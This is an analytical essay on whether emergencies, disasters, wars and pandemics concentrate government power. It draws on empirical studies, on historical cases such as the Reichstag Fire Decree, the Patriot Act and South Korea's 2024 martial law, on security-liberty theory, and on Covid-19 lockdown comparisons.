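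Critics also find Higgs's use of ideology too flexible. Nobody measured what Americans thought government was for in 1890 or 1917. Without separate evidence of opinion, Higgs can say that it changed if a power persists and that it didn't if the power lapses, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

The remaining criticism, and the most important here, is that a large government can be well checked. A pensions agency that answers to parliament and the courts adds a lot to public spending but very little to concentrated power, whereas a secret police force can be small and inexpensive and still concentrate a lot of power. To learn whether emergencies concentrate power, we need to measure the checks on rulers rather than the size of the state.

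### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

Two political scientists, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, have tried to do this for 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They measured democracy using V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries on factors such as elections, courts and media freedom. The ratings show 54 cases in which a democracy substantially eroded or broke down. Lührmann and Rooney matched these with records of declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

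*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) reported that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), raised the figure to 75%. These are relative figures, so if a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to erode in an ordinary year, its chance under an emergency would be 3.2% on the earlier estimate and 3.5% on the later one. Both editions address the same question and cover the same number of countries over the same period, so the difference shows that such estimates depend on choices about data and method. The most precise claim they support is that democracies are over 50% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

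It is hard to tell from this figure whether emergencies cause democratic erosion. An emergency might do so by freeing a leader from parliament and the courts. But a leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, and then the intention causes both. A coup attempt or an insurgency could also lead to an emergency and separately damage democracy. The 2019 title reflects this by calling emergencies both a "symptom" and an "accelerator" of decline. The 2020 abstract makes a stronger claim, though still only that emergencies "might inspire" decline.

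Lührmann and Rooney also report, in a Good Authority article for a general audience, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), that democracy collapsed in 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often democracy collapsed in declines without an emergency.

Cause and effect are easier to separate in the evidence on war. *War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026) covers 135 armed conflicts since 1948 and compares each country that fought with countries that stayed at peace over the same years. The fighting countries' V-Dem democracy scores fell by about 3% when conflict began and kept falling for eight years, although the median conflict lasted only three. After a decade, their scores were 13% lower than those of the comparison countries. Democracy had been improving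 slightly in these countries before the fighting, so it is unlikely that they were already in decline.

This is the ratchet effect measured in liberties and checks on power instead of budgets, and it is stronger than Higgs's spending figures suggest. Benmelech and Monteiro found the decline in civil wars but not in wars between states, in first conflicts but not repeated ones, and where governments won but not where they lost. Winning may be so bad for democracy because a victorious government has a loyal army and few opponents left to restrain it. Governments that weakened democracy were no more likely to win.

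*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), published by the Israel Democracy Institute, compares how leaders used emergencies in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Each country had at least 15 consecutive years of democracy before it began to decline. Leaders in all five used formal emergency powers. They also used ordinary laws that gave them similar powers, and emergency rhetoric that made measures seem too urgent to debate. In Hungary, the clearest example, Viktor Orbán's government kept some form of emergency in force almost continuously from 2015, citing migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine, and often used its powers for unrelated purposes.

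Dagan and Benvenisty compared only countries that had declined, so their comparison can't show how often emergencies end badly. They point out that many democracies have come through emergencies intact. India has experienced both outcomes. Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and limited judicial review during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977. Voters then removed it from office, and the next parliament reversed the limit and made emergencies harder to declare. More recently, Narendra Modi's government used emergency measures as part of ending the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir.

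### What happens after a storm?

Because politicians can't cause hurricanes, a decline in democracy after one is probably due to the hurricane or the response to it. Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu (2022) used this reasoning in *Storm Autocracies* to study island countries from 1950 to 2020. They chose islands because a storm can cross most of a small one, while even a very destructive hurricane hits only part of a country like the United States. Their data cover 47 islands, 35 with at least one storm and 12 with none, though the main analysis leaves out the very largest and smallest.

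In the year after a storm, an island's score on Polity2, a standard measure of democracy, fell by about 4.25%. That is less than one point on the scale of −10 to 10, whether the percentage refers to the score or to the full range. Scores showed almost no trend before the storms and stayed lower for a few years afterwards. Rahman and colleagues found no such effect in landlocked or coastal countries, which supports their reasoning about islands but also means the result may not apply elsewhere.

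They explain the drop as a kind of bargain. After a storm, a government that provides no relief risks a revolt, and relief is cheaper than fighting one. Once people have food and shelter, they are less willing to rebel even if the government restricts their political rights. One of the researchers says in Deakin University's *Disaster aid helps fund rise of 'storm autocrats' in island nations* that the government "effectively buys a social license to oppress them". Foreign disaster aid can help pay for the relief.

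Their historical example is Rafael Trujillo, who had been president of the Dominican Republic for less than a month in 1930 when a hurricane killed 2,000 people in the capital. Congress suspended constitutional guarantees. Trujillo organised relief quickly and well, and imposed martial law that lasted until 1934. By the time it ended he had silenced the opposition, and his dictatorship continued for decades.

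Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues (2024) found something close to the opposite in *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters*, which covered 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Freedom of expression and the participation of civic groups improved briefly after disasters, but elections did not become freer. One of their examples is the 1985 Mexican earthquake, which exposed the incompetence and corruption of an authoritarian government and forced the ruling party to recognise opposition groups.

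These findings are compatible because a disaster weakens whoever handles it badly. Trujillo gained control after delivering relief, while Mexico's rulers lost some after failing to deliver it. Rydén and colleagues also included many autocracies, where freedom could increase but had less room to fall.

Whether disasters weaken a democracy seems to depend largely on how well the state copes. Beacham and Hafner-Burton (2024), in *Climate Disasters Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, studied nearly 100 democracies from the 1970s to 2021 and found that repeated natural disasters made backsliding 1.5 times more likely, particularly in states with little capacity to respond. They mainly blame emergency measures that governments then struggled to reverse. In their account, poor relief leads to unrest, and unrest leads to repression. Germany avoided this after its 2021 floods, when the government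 recovered from early criticism and responded capably.

That is some of the most direct evidence that protection reduces pressure for control, but a capable state usually has strong courts as well as good flood defences, and it is hard to tell which of them protects democracy. Rahman and colleagues' bargain suggests that relief, by contrast, can strengthen the ruler who hands it out. Sturdy houses avoid this problem because when fewer people lose their homes, fewer depend on the government for shelter, and the government has less to offer them in exchange for their rights.

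In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over man-made events at home, but not with those declared over natural disasters. An independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government made abuse less likely.

People might reasonably accept some political risk if emergency powers saved many lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether they do in research that became a chapter of *State of Emergency*, using up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They compared deaths from natural disasters with the number of people affected, so that larger disasters would not distort the result. A larger share of those affected died where the constitution offered the executive more emergency powers, especially the power to suspend rights.

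The researchers suspect that governments use disasters for other ends, but one of their own results makes this explanation uncertain. Whether a government had actually declared an emergency made no significant difference to deaths. If using the powers caused deaths, one would expect more of them where governments used those powers. Generous emergency clauses may instead be common in countries that are bad at disaster relief for other reasons. The study doesn't support the idea that such powers save lives, but it doesn't prove that they cause deaths either.

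### Berlin, 1933

One of the most notorious emergency decrees in history followed a fire at the German parliament building in Berlin on the night of 27 February 1933, four weeks after Adolf Hitler became chancellor. Police arrested a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside the building, and the Nazis announced that a communist uprising had begun. Most historians think van der Lubbe acted alone, though some dispute it.

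The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, and protection against arbitrary arrest, and it let the central government take over the German states. It applied "until further notice" and remained in force until the regime fell in 1945. The police arrested thousands of communists, including members of parliament. On 23 March, with the communist deputies in prison or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws by itself.

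Hindenburg had acted under Article 48 of the constitution, which allowed the president to suspend basic rights by decree in an emergency. Parliament could cancel an emergency decree by a simple majority, but the president could dissolve parliament. When parliament cancelled a budget decree in July 1930, Hindenburg dissolved parliament and reissued the decree. By 1932 the president was issuing about sixty emergency decrees a year while parliament passed five laws. Germans had therefore grown used to government by decree before Hitler took office, much as Higgs's theory would predict.

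Stopping van der Lubbe before he set fire to the Reichstag would almost certainly not have saved German democracy. Hitler had wanted an enabling act from the start, and his cabinet had already restricted newspapers and public meetings by decree on 4 February 1933. The fire gave him a better excuse and probably saved him some time.

The Depression did matter. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after it had put around six million Germans out of work. Better protection against a banking crisis might have done far more for the republic than better protection against arson. This supports the claim that disasters concentrate power, but it also shows that there can be many steps between the hazard and the concentration of power, and that it would have been hard in 1928 to know which hazard to guard against.

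### Washington, 2001 to 2015

The attacks of 11 September 2001 created a real emergency. Nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people, and nobody knew whether more attacks would follow. Six weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which the Senate had passed by 98 votes to 1. The act made it easier for the government to monitor communications, search property and obtain business records. It included several proposals that Congress had previously declined to pass.

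Members of Congress knew they were acting in a hurry, so they set a number of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made 14 of 16 such powers permanent and only extended the other two, one of which was Section 215, on business records. From 2006 a court that meets in secret accepted the government's argument that this section allowed the National Security Agency to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long.

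The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents to journalists. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, then reviewed the programme and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Section 215 was due to expire again a few weeks later, and in June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. Investigators now had to ask phone companies for records connected with a specific search term.

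This took nearly fourteen years and reversed one programme. The Department of Homeland Security, the 2001 law authorising military force, and most of the Patriot Act remained. For more than two decades, successive presidents renewed the national emergency that Bush had declared three days after the attacks. But courts continued to rule against the government, and the opposition won Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008. The increase in surveillance lasted, but democratic competition in the United States did not collapse as it did after emergencies in Germany and Turkey.

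The expiry dates had very different results in 2006 and 2015. An expiry date forces legislators to vote, but in 2006 the public did not know how the government would interpret the law. By 2015 Snowden had revealed the interpretation, and the deadline gave reformers some leverage. Expiry dates seem to work best when someone outside the executive knows how it has used the power.

September 11 is also the strongest of the three cases for protection. The hijackers could enter the cockpits because the doors were flimsy. Airlines fitted reinforced, locked doors soon afterwards, at a modest cost and without reducing anyone's liberty. If they had done so in 2000, the plot would have been far harder to carry out, and without the attacks Congress would probably not have passed anything like the Patriot Act in autumn 2001. Al-Qaeda might still have tried something else, as it had already bombed two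 American embassies and a warship.

### Seoul, 2024

On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He said he had to protect the country from "anti-state forces" and complained about the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly and had cut his budget. There had been no attack or disaster. An order banned all political activity, and soldiers went to the Assembly and the election commission.

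South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. Citizens gathered outside, parliamentary staff barricaded the doors, and lawmakers got past the soldiers and police, some by climbing fences. At about one in the morning, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon's cabinet lifted it before dawn, about six hours after he declared it.

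The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, finding that the decree had no legal grounds and broke the required procedures (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, ruling that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). Yoon appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and resisting arrest. Five former commanders who carried out his orders received sentences of 9 to 18 years (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*).

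Weimar Germany's constitution, like South Korea's, let parliament cancel an emergency. But Hindenburg could respond by dissolving parliament, and after the Reichstag fire the police jailed many of the deputies who would have voted against Hitler. A South Korean president cannot dissolve the Assembly, so Yoon could only stop the vote by force, and his soldiers hesitated. Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2026) rightly credits independent courts and citizen resistance for the outcome. Dagan and Benvenisty rightly add the hesitation of the security forces, which nobody could have counted on. If the troops had sealed the building an hour earlier, the Assembly might not have been able to vote.

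### How much would preventing disasters change?

Suppose that democracies spend a share $s$ of their years under a state of emergency, and that an emergency multiplies the yearly risk of erosion by $r$. If emergencies really cause all of that extra risk, abolishing them would cut the total risk by

$$\frac{s(r-1)}{1+s(r-1)}.$$

Lührmann and Rooney's higher estimate gives $r = 1.75$. If we assume, for illustration, that $s$ is one-fifth, preventing every emergency would reduce democratic erosion by about 13%. If better protection could prevent only half of the emergencies, the reduction would be between 6% and 7%. It would be smaller with the lower estimate, or if leaders' intentions explain part of the association. That is a worthwhile benefit, but most erosion would still happen, through elected leaders who pack courts and take over the media in ordinary times.

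Protection also works best on the emergencies that seem to do the least political harm. Flood defences and vaccines can prevent or soften natural disasters. Peltz finds no link between these disasters and decline, while Rahman and colleagues find a small one on islands. Civil wars do much more damage, according to Benmelech and Monteiro, but sturdier buildings do little to prevent them. Protection can stop some terrorism, since locked cockpit doors can prevent a hijacking but not every plot.

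Protection against catastrophe cannot stop leaders from declaring emergencies on a pretext. Yoon declared martial law without a disaster, and in 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency on the Mexican border to obtain money for a wall. In his doctoral thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, Rooney uses constitutional data going back to 1816 and concludes that strong emergency powers give leaders an incentive to foment conflict. He also finds that wider executive discretion helps states fight domestic terrorism, so removing the powers would make that harder. Still, limiting what a leader gains from an emergency could prevent some emergencies and would make the rest easier to end.

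The case for prevention is stronger for catastrophes larger than any in these datasets. A hurricane or a local war leaves most of the country's courts, newspapers and opposition parties functioning, but a pathogen that killed a tenth of the population might not, and the survivors might demand far more control than Americans did in 2001. No one can estimate these effects from a record of storms and coups, but the institutions that stopped Yoon depended on people being able to leave their homes, reach parliament and vote.

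## Does safety have to be bought with liberty?

Leaders who take emergency powers usually say that the country must give up some freedom to be safe. Yoon said so when nobody had attacked South Korea. But restrictions do sometimes save lives, and then it matters how much freedom people lose and whether better protection would let them keep more of it. The best-known account of this tradeoff is *Terror in the Balance*, by the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007).

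### The frontier

In *The Social Cost Frontier*, Blackman (2011) describes a graph by Posner and Vermeule with liberty on the horizontal axis and security, meaning the state's ability to protect people, on the vertical axis. A downward-sloping curve, the frontier, shows the best combinations a society can achieve. A society on the frontier can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. In *Security and Liberty*, a reply to critics, Vermeule (2014) points out that a society below the frontier can improve both, because its government is wasting something.

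The American phone-records programme was probably below the curve, since it intruded on nearly everyone and seems to have achieved very little. Flimsy cockpit doors were also below it. Such examples don't refute the trade-off thesis, but it is perhaps too easy to defend, because its defenders can place any useless restriction below the curve. How much the thesis matters in practice therefore depends on how often governments are on the curve.

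New defences move the frontier between security and liberty outwards. Let $S = F(L, D)$ be the most security a society can have with liberty $L$ and defences $D$. $F$ falls as $L$ rises, but better defences raise $F$ for any given $L$. Suppose a hazard would kill 1,000 people a year, and restrictions on movement cut that to 500. Engineers then develop a defence that prevents 80% of the remaining deaths, with or without the restrictions. The country can keep the restrictions and expect 100 deaths a year, or lift them and expect 200. Even if it lifts them, people are both safer and freer than they were with the restrictions alone.

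The defence makes lighter control possible, but it doesn't determine which of these options the country chooses. The two estimates for an earlier Covid-19 vaccine reflected the same choice, since one assumed restrictions stayed the same and the other assumed they were lifted. Officials have a reason to keep restrictions, because voters may blame them for the extra hundred deaths and give them little credit for the restored freedom.

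Some kinds of protection even strengthen the case for compulsion. Suppose a vaccine prevents a share $e$ of the harm among people who take it, and a mandate raises the share of people vaccinated from $c_0$ to $c_1$. Ignoring any effect on transmission, the mandate prevents a further share $e(c_1-c_0)$ of the total harm. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% therefore prevents a further 10% of the harm if the vaccine is 50% effective, and 18% if it is 90% effective. So a better vaccine makes a mandate more useful, even though it makes a lockdown less useful. Filtered air, by contrast, protects everyone in the room without requiring them to do anything, though a government may still have to compel landlords to install the filters.

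### Who should choose?

Posner and Vermeule want the executive to choose the point on the frontier between security and liberty. In an emergency, they would let it use any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, without judges second-guessing it. According to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), their central argument is about competence. They argue that judicial review helps only if the government's emergency policies are inaccurate on average and judges can improve them, and they think few or no areas of policy meet both conditions.

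*Foolish Deference* (Huq 2007) disputes the first condition, arguing that mounting evidence of negligence, including cash that went missing in Iraq, contradicted the Bush administration's claims to competence. This is fair, but the executive's carelessness doesn't make judges experts on terrorism. A review also titled *Terror in the Balance* has a better answer. Judges already check whether ordinary government agencies have acted reasonably, without taking over their work, and the review argues that they should do the same here.

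The phone-records case supports that answer. The appeals judges who ruled against the programme in 2015 had to interpret the statute, which didn't require knowing more about terrorism than the National Security Agency did. But the secret court had accepted the government's reading of the same statute, so judicial review seems to help most when the judges also hear from someone opposing the government and the public can see the result.

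### Whose liberty, and whose security?

The graph has one axis for everyone's liberty and one for everyone's security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had already objected to this way of thinking in *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), because the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. For example, police in a country of 300 million might save 300 lives a year by repeatedly detaining and questioning the 3 million members of one religion. The loss of liberty looks small when averaged over the population, but it is severe for those 3 million people, and nearly all of the people saved are outside that group.

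Security is also unevenly distributed. The philosopher McCabe (2022), in *How Does a Country Balance Its National Security with Civil Liberties*, admits that his judgement about airport security may reflect how much more likely he is to be on a plane than walking through a high-crime Chicago neighbourhood. A government can spend heavily in the name of national security on the dangers that worry influential people.

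Surveys suggest that people with less power are more reluctant to trade liberty for safety. In the pandemic surveys by Alsan and colleagues, the poorest quarter of respondents were 14 percentage points less willing to sacrifice their rights than the richest quarter. Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans, although Covid-19 hit them harder. People who supported the governing party were 4 points more willing. These are correlations, but they are what we would expect if people considered who would use emergency powers and against whom.

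Waldron also objects that reducing liberty usually makes the state stronger, and people need security against the state as well as against terrorists. He insists on evidence that a restriction will work, because frightened people may want the government to do something even if it achieves nothing. Posner and Vermeule can accept both points in principle by counting abuse of power as a harm and useless restrictions as waste, but the official who does the counting works for the institution that gains the power.

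Another argument is that security should come first. If people who live in terror can't enjoy any of their rights, protecting them doesn't sacrifice rights. Waldron (2009) considers this argument in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, drawing on the philosopher Henry Shue. It is persuasive for someone in a war zone, but much less so for a country deciding whether to make a tiny risk slightly smaller, because its citizens already have enough security to speak, vote and travel.

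### Ackerman's escalator

The constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman accepts that governments will restrict liberty after an attack and tries to ensure that the restrictions are temporary. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he fears a cycle in which each successful attack leads to repressive laws, another group attacks anyway, and the public demands harsher laws. He expected that even four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

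Traditional emergency powers are meant to save a state that might otherwise fall. Ackerman argues that terrorists can kill huge numbers of people but can't replace the government of a mature democracy. After an attack, he says, the state instead needs to reassure people that it is in control and is acting to prevent a second strike. He would therefore let it detain suspects temporarily, even without reasonable suspicion. He thinks early dragnets might catch a few real conspirators, and acknowledges that they also provide "appropriate television footage for calming public anxieties".

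His scheme works as follows:

1. The executive can act alone only until the legislature is able to vote.
2. A simple majority can keep the emergency going for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%.
4. Opposition parties hold most of the seats on the oversight committees. They nominate three candidates for each chair, and the governing party picks one.
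5. The executive gives these committees complete and immediate access to its documents, and they report to the legislature before every vote, in secret session if necessary.
6. When the emergency ends, an inquiry led by the opposition publishes a report within a year.

Ackerman would also compensate people and let courts restrain predictable abuses. At the 80% stage, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency. Legislators who feared looking weak could vote for the emergency at first and against it later, once they had proved their resolve. Presidents who knew they would soon need the opposition's votes would also have a reason to use the powers gently.

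France's emergency after the Paris attacks gives a rough idea of how Ackerman's escalator might have worked. When the National Assembly voted on the third extension, in May 2016, only 46 members voted in favour and 20 against. That is just under the 70% Ackerman's timetable would have required, so the emergency would have lapsed, though more members would surely have turned up if the result had been in doubt. In July a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, and the Assembly extended the emergency by 489 votes to 26, which would have met any of Ackerman's thresholds. He concedes that the escalator would not stop an emergency if terrorists kept succeeding.

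Ackerman anticipates the worry that once the machinery exists, officials will use it for moderate crises. Instead of such machinery, Americans have relied on judges, who let the government do a great deal during a crisis and disapprove afterwards. In *Korematsu* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion order against Japanese Americans, and Congress compensated survivors of the camps in 1988. Ackerman thinks this slow correction can work if serious emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime, but not if attacks are frequent. The United States had no attack on the scale of September 11 in the two decades after he wrote, so his case for new machinery is less urgent than it looked in 2004.

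Others objected to the powers themselves. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject the scheme except as a thought experiment and complain that its powers are vague. A review in The New York Review of Books calls it "little more than a flawed preventive detention law", because the government could round up thousands of people without showing any court a factual basis, and officials could still claim extraordinary powers under other laws. The second complaint is particularly damaging, since the phone-records programme ran for years without relying on a formal emergency power of this kind, so the escalator would not have applied to it.

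Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that if politicians exploit panic to gain power, as Ackerman says, it is hard to see why they would pass the law he proposes to stop them. One answer is that countries sometimes limit their leaders' powers after a bad experience. Poland lived under martial law in the early 1980s, and its later constitution limits a state of emergency to 90 days, with a single extension of up to 60. Ackerman considers that too rigid, because a government facing a continuing danger might break the law when the time ran out.

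Leaders can also loosen such limits. When Ackerman wrote, Hungary's constitution required two-thirds of parliament to agree before an emergency began. Orbán's party later held two-thirds of the seats for much of his time in office, so the opposition could not have used such a rule to block an emergency. An 80% threshold would have let the opposition block one, but Orbán's party could have removed that threshold, because two-thirds of parliament could also amend the constitution.

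### Does fear make people give up rights?

Ackerman assumes that frightened people want the government to act, and survey evidence largely supports him. *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver 2004) used a national survey of more than 1,400 Americans from between November 2001 and January 2002. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberties for security, however threatened they felt, and African Americans were much less willing than other respondents. According to Michigan State University, where the two researchers worked, over half of respondents worried that a bioterrorist attack could directly affect them or their families, yet most were unwilling to give up most liberties.

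A survey like this can't establish that the fear came first, since people who care less about civil liberties may also be more alert to threats. Experiments avoid that problem. *Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism* varied the threat, the invasiveness of the policy, and whether the terrorism was domestic or transnational. A greater threat made people willing to accept larger losses of liberty.

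In a pandemic experiment on privacy, Alsan and colleagues asked respondents how many people a policy would have to save, out of every 100 who would otherwise die of Covid-19, before they would support it. The comparison group's average was 49 for tracking infected people's phones and 55 for tracking everyone's. Worry about health, raised by material on overwhelmed hospitals, lowered these figures by about 11 and 14. It also raised support for relaxing democratic rights and procedures by almost 14 percentage points.

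However, people don't always see a trade-off between safety and liberty. Davis and Silver asked respondents to choose between giving up some liberties to curb terrorism and preserving freedom at some risk, so neither option suited someone who thinks surveillance is useless or harmless. In *Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*, the political scientists Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020) used a 2007 telephone survey of 1,036 American adults. It asked about five policies, including wiretaps, email searches and compulsory identity cards, with separate questions on whether each would reduce terrorism and whether it would violate privacy. On average, fewer than one in five respondents thought a policy would do both. Over a third thought it would violate privacy without reducing terrorism, and about as many thought it would reduce terrorism without violating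 privacy.

The frontier concerns what policies do, so this finding about people's beliefs doesn't refute it. But it complicates the link between fear and demand for control. In the same survey, feeling more threatened went with more support for a policy, such as wiretapping, only among people who thought the policy worked.

Trust in government may affect people's willingness to give up rights as much as fear does. Newser's *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security* reports a USA Today/Gallup poll in which about 25% of Americans would give up basic civil liberties for security, down from 47% in January 2002. The share who trusted the government "a great deal" to keep them safe also fell, from 41% to 24%. General trust in government dropped much sooner, from over 60% just after the attacks to about 30% by late 2004, according to an Independent Institute review of Davis's later book. Meanwhile,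 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found little sign that fear of terrorism had waned a decade and a half after the attacks. So Americans probably became less willing to give up rights because they had lost trust in the government, not because they felt safer.

### Does reassurance make people want their rights back?

None of these studies directly tests whether protection lowers fear-driven demand for control. Alsan and colleagues' weekly surveys come closest. Between the end of March and mid-June 2020, people's willingness to sacrifice rights fell by up to a fifth of a standard deviation as cases and worry declined. But no vaccine was available yet, and governments had imposed lockdowns in the meantime. People may have wanted less control because it had worked, or because they were tired of it.

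Their estimate of the effect of local deaths uses weeks when deaths fell as well as weeks when they rose. They fit one slope to both, so they assume, without testing it, that falling deaths reduce demand as much as rising deaths increase it.

Reassurance itself does seem possible. *When the “Laws of Fear” Do Not Apply* (Shelby and Hoffman, 2017) reports three experiments in which learning about effective counter-terrorism made Americans more confident that governments could protect people, while news of ineffectual efforts did not. In the third experiment, people who watched a news report about a bus bombing in Israel became less willing to travel there. Those who watched the same report followed by an Israeli army training video were as willing to travel as people who had seen neither. Hoffman, in *People feel safer when they see effective counterterrorism policies in action*, says the training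 video "erased" the effect of the news report.

That result counts against the Cato Institute's argument that policymakers can do little or nothing to reduce fear of terrorism. It also suggests that Ackerman's dragnets might reassure nobody once people learned that most of the detainees were innocent. But the experiments measured confidence and travel plans, not willingness to give up rights, and someone impressed by soldiers might want more of them.

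In *Public support for more stringent vaccine policies increases with vaccine effectiveness*, a survey of 42,417 people in the G7 countries, Koenig, Savani and colleagues (2024) varied how much protection a hypothetical Covid-19 booster gave. In the first of two experiments, they told each group a different figure, from 50% to 90%, then asked about four policies, including fines and bans from public places for people who refused the booster. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 70% increased support for coercion by a tiny 0.061 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and raising it to 90% added nothing more. In the second experiment, support for fines was 34% when the booster was less effective than earlier vaccines and 38% when it was equally effective.

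Better protection therefore made people slightly more supportive of coercion, as expected from the arithmetic of mandates. This doesn't show that protection generally increases demand for control, because the policies in the study forced people to take the protection itself. The researchers didn't ask whether a better booster would make respondents less willing to accept a lockdown. Researchers at the University of Exeter found some evidence of this in France, Germany and Sweden, where vaccinated people supported lifting restrictions for the vaccinated more than unvaccinated people did. But the vaccinated stood to gain, and may have differed from the unvaccinated in other ways.

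The kind of protection may matter as well as its strength. *Liberté, Égalité, Crédibilité*, an eight-country study of attitudes to pandemic policy, describes a theory that people who feel they have lost control of their lives seek it through a powerful government. If that is right, a home test or an air purifier should reduce demand for government control more than an equally effective state-run programme, because it lets people act against the danger themselves.

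## What did Covid-19 show about protection and lockdowns?

Covid-19 reached nearly every country within a few months, and governments had very different defences against it. The pandemic is therefore the closest thing we have to a test of whether protection reduces government control, though the countries also differed in many other ways.

### Why governments locked down

Lombardy, the Italian region where the virus first spread widely, had about 720 intensive-care beds before the pandemic. By early April 2020, nearly 1,400 Covid-19 patients there were in intensive care. In the worst weeks, patient numbers doubled every three or four days, so a half-full hospital would be full within a few days. Tests were scarce, no drug was shown to save lives until June, and the first vaccines were nine months away. A stay-at-home order needed no equipment and could start the next morning.

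On 12 March the British government stopped trying to test everyone with symptoms and trace their contacts, because laboratories could process only a few thousand tests a day. Four days later a modelling team at Imperial College London estimated that even the best mix of measures milder than a lockdown would leave demand for hospital beds at least eight times what the country could meet. Britain locked down on 23 March.

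### Two places with other tools

MERS, a related and deadlier virus, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. In response, parliament let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020. By March, laboratories were running more than 10,000 tests a day. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020.

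| | Stringency index (0 to 100) | Deaths by early September 2020 | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | average of 24 until May 2021 | 7 | 0.3 |
| South Korea | peak of 82 on 6 April 2020, then 44 | about 330 | 6 |
| Italy | 93 in early May 2020 | about 35,500 | 590 |
| United Kingdom | 69 to 76 in May and June 2020 | about 41,500 | 620 |

The stringency index comes from a tracker, run at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, that recorded policies in 185 countries until the end of 2022. The index averages nine measures, including school closures, travel limits and stay-at-home rules. Taiwan's figure is from *Effectiveness of controlling COVID-19 epidemic by implementing soft lockdown policy* (Chan, Chou and colleagues, 2022), and the Italian and British figures are from *Economic and social impacts of COVID-19 and public health measures*.

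South Korea's peak stringency score is surprisingly high. Kim reports in *COVID-19 Response Intensifies This Month... Oxford University 'Policy Stringency Index' Rebounds* that only five of 16 comparable G20 countries ever scored higher. Yet South Korea never ordered the whole country to stay at home. The index scores rules as written, and a country can score high even if its rules cover only part of its territory. According to *COVID-19 infodemic on Facebook and containment measures*, Italy's score rose from 19 to 70 on 23 February 2020, when the government had sealed off only 11 northern towns. The two countries differed more clearly soon after late April, when South Korea's score had fallen to 44 and Italy's was still 93.

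South Korea and Taiwan both intruded deeply on some people's lives. South Korean investigators could obtain phone locations, card payments and camera footage without a warrant, and local authorities published patients' movements in enough detail for neighbours to recognise some of them. After an outbreak in the nightlife district of Itaewon in May 2020, officials collected phone data on about 10,000 people who had been nearby. Some of them feared that a visit to a gay club would become public. Taiwan tracked the phones of people in its 14-day quarantine and fined one migrant worker about $3,500 for stepping out of his room for eight seconds.

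These controls restricted few people at a time. If one person in a hundred spends 14 days in quarantine, the average loss is about three and a half hours per person, whereas a lockdown restricts everyone for weeks. The average doesn't show how much those few people lose, which was Waldron's complaint about the image of balance. Still, most people in Taiwan went to work, school and restaurants throughout 2020. Testing and tracing let these governments use narrow controls instead of broad ones.

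Taiwan relied mainly on border controls. The virus got past them in spring 2021, when only about one person in a hundred had received a vaccine dose. The government closed schools, limited indoor gatherings to five people and restricted restaurants to takeaway. Chan and colleagues call this a "soft" lockdown because people could still leave home freely, but the stringency index averaged 70 while it lasted. At the peak, each case in Taipei led to 3.66 others, and two weeks of restrictions brought that number below one. Restrictions returned within days of the border protection failing, as the need claim predicts.

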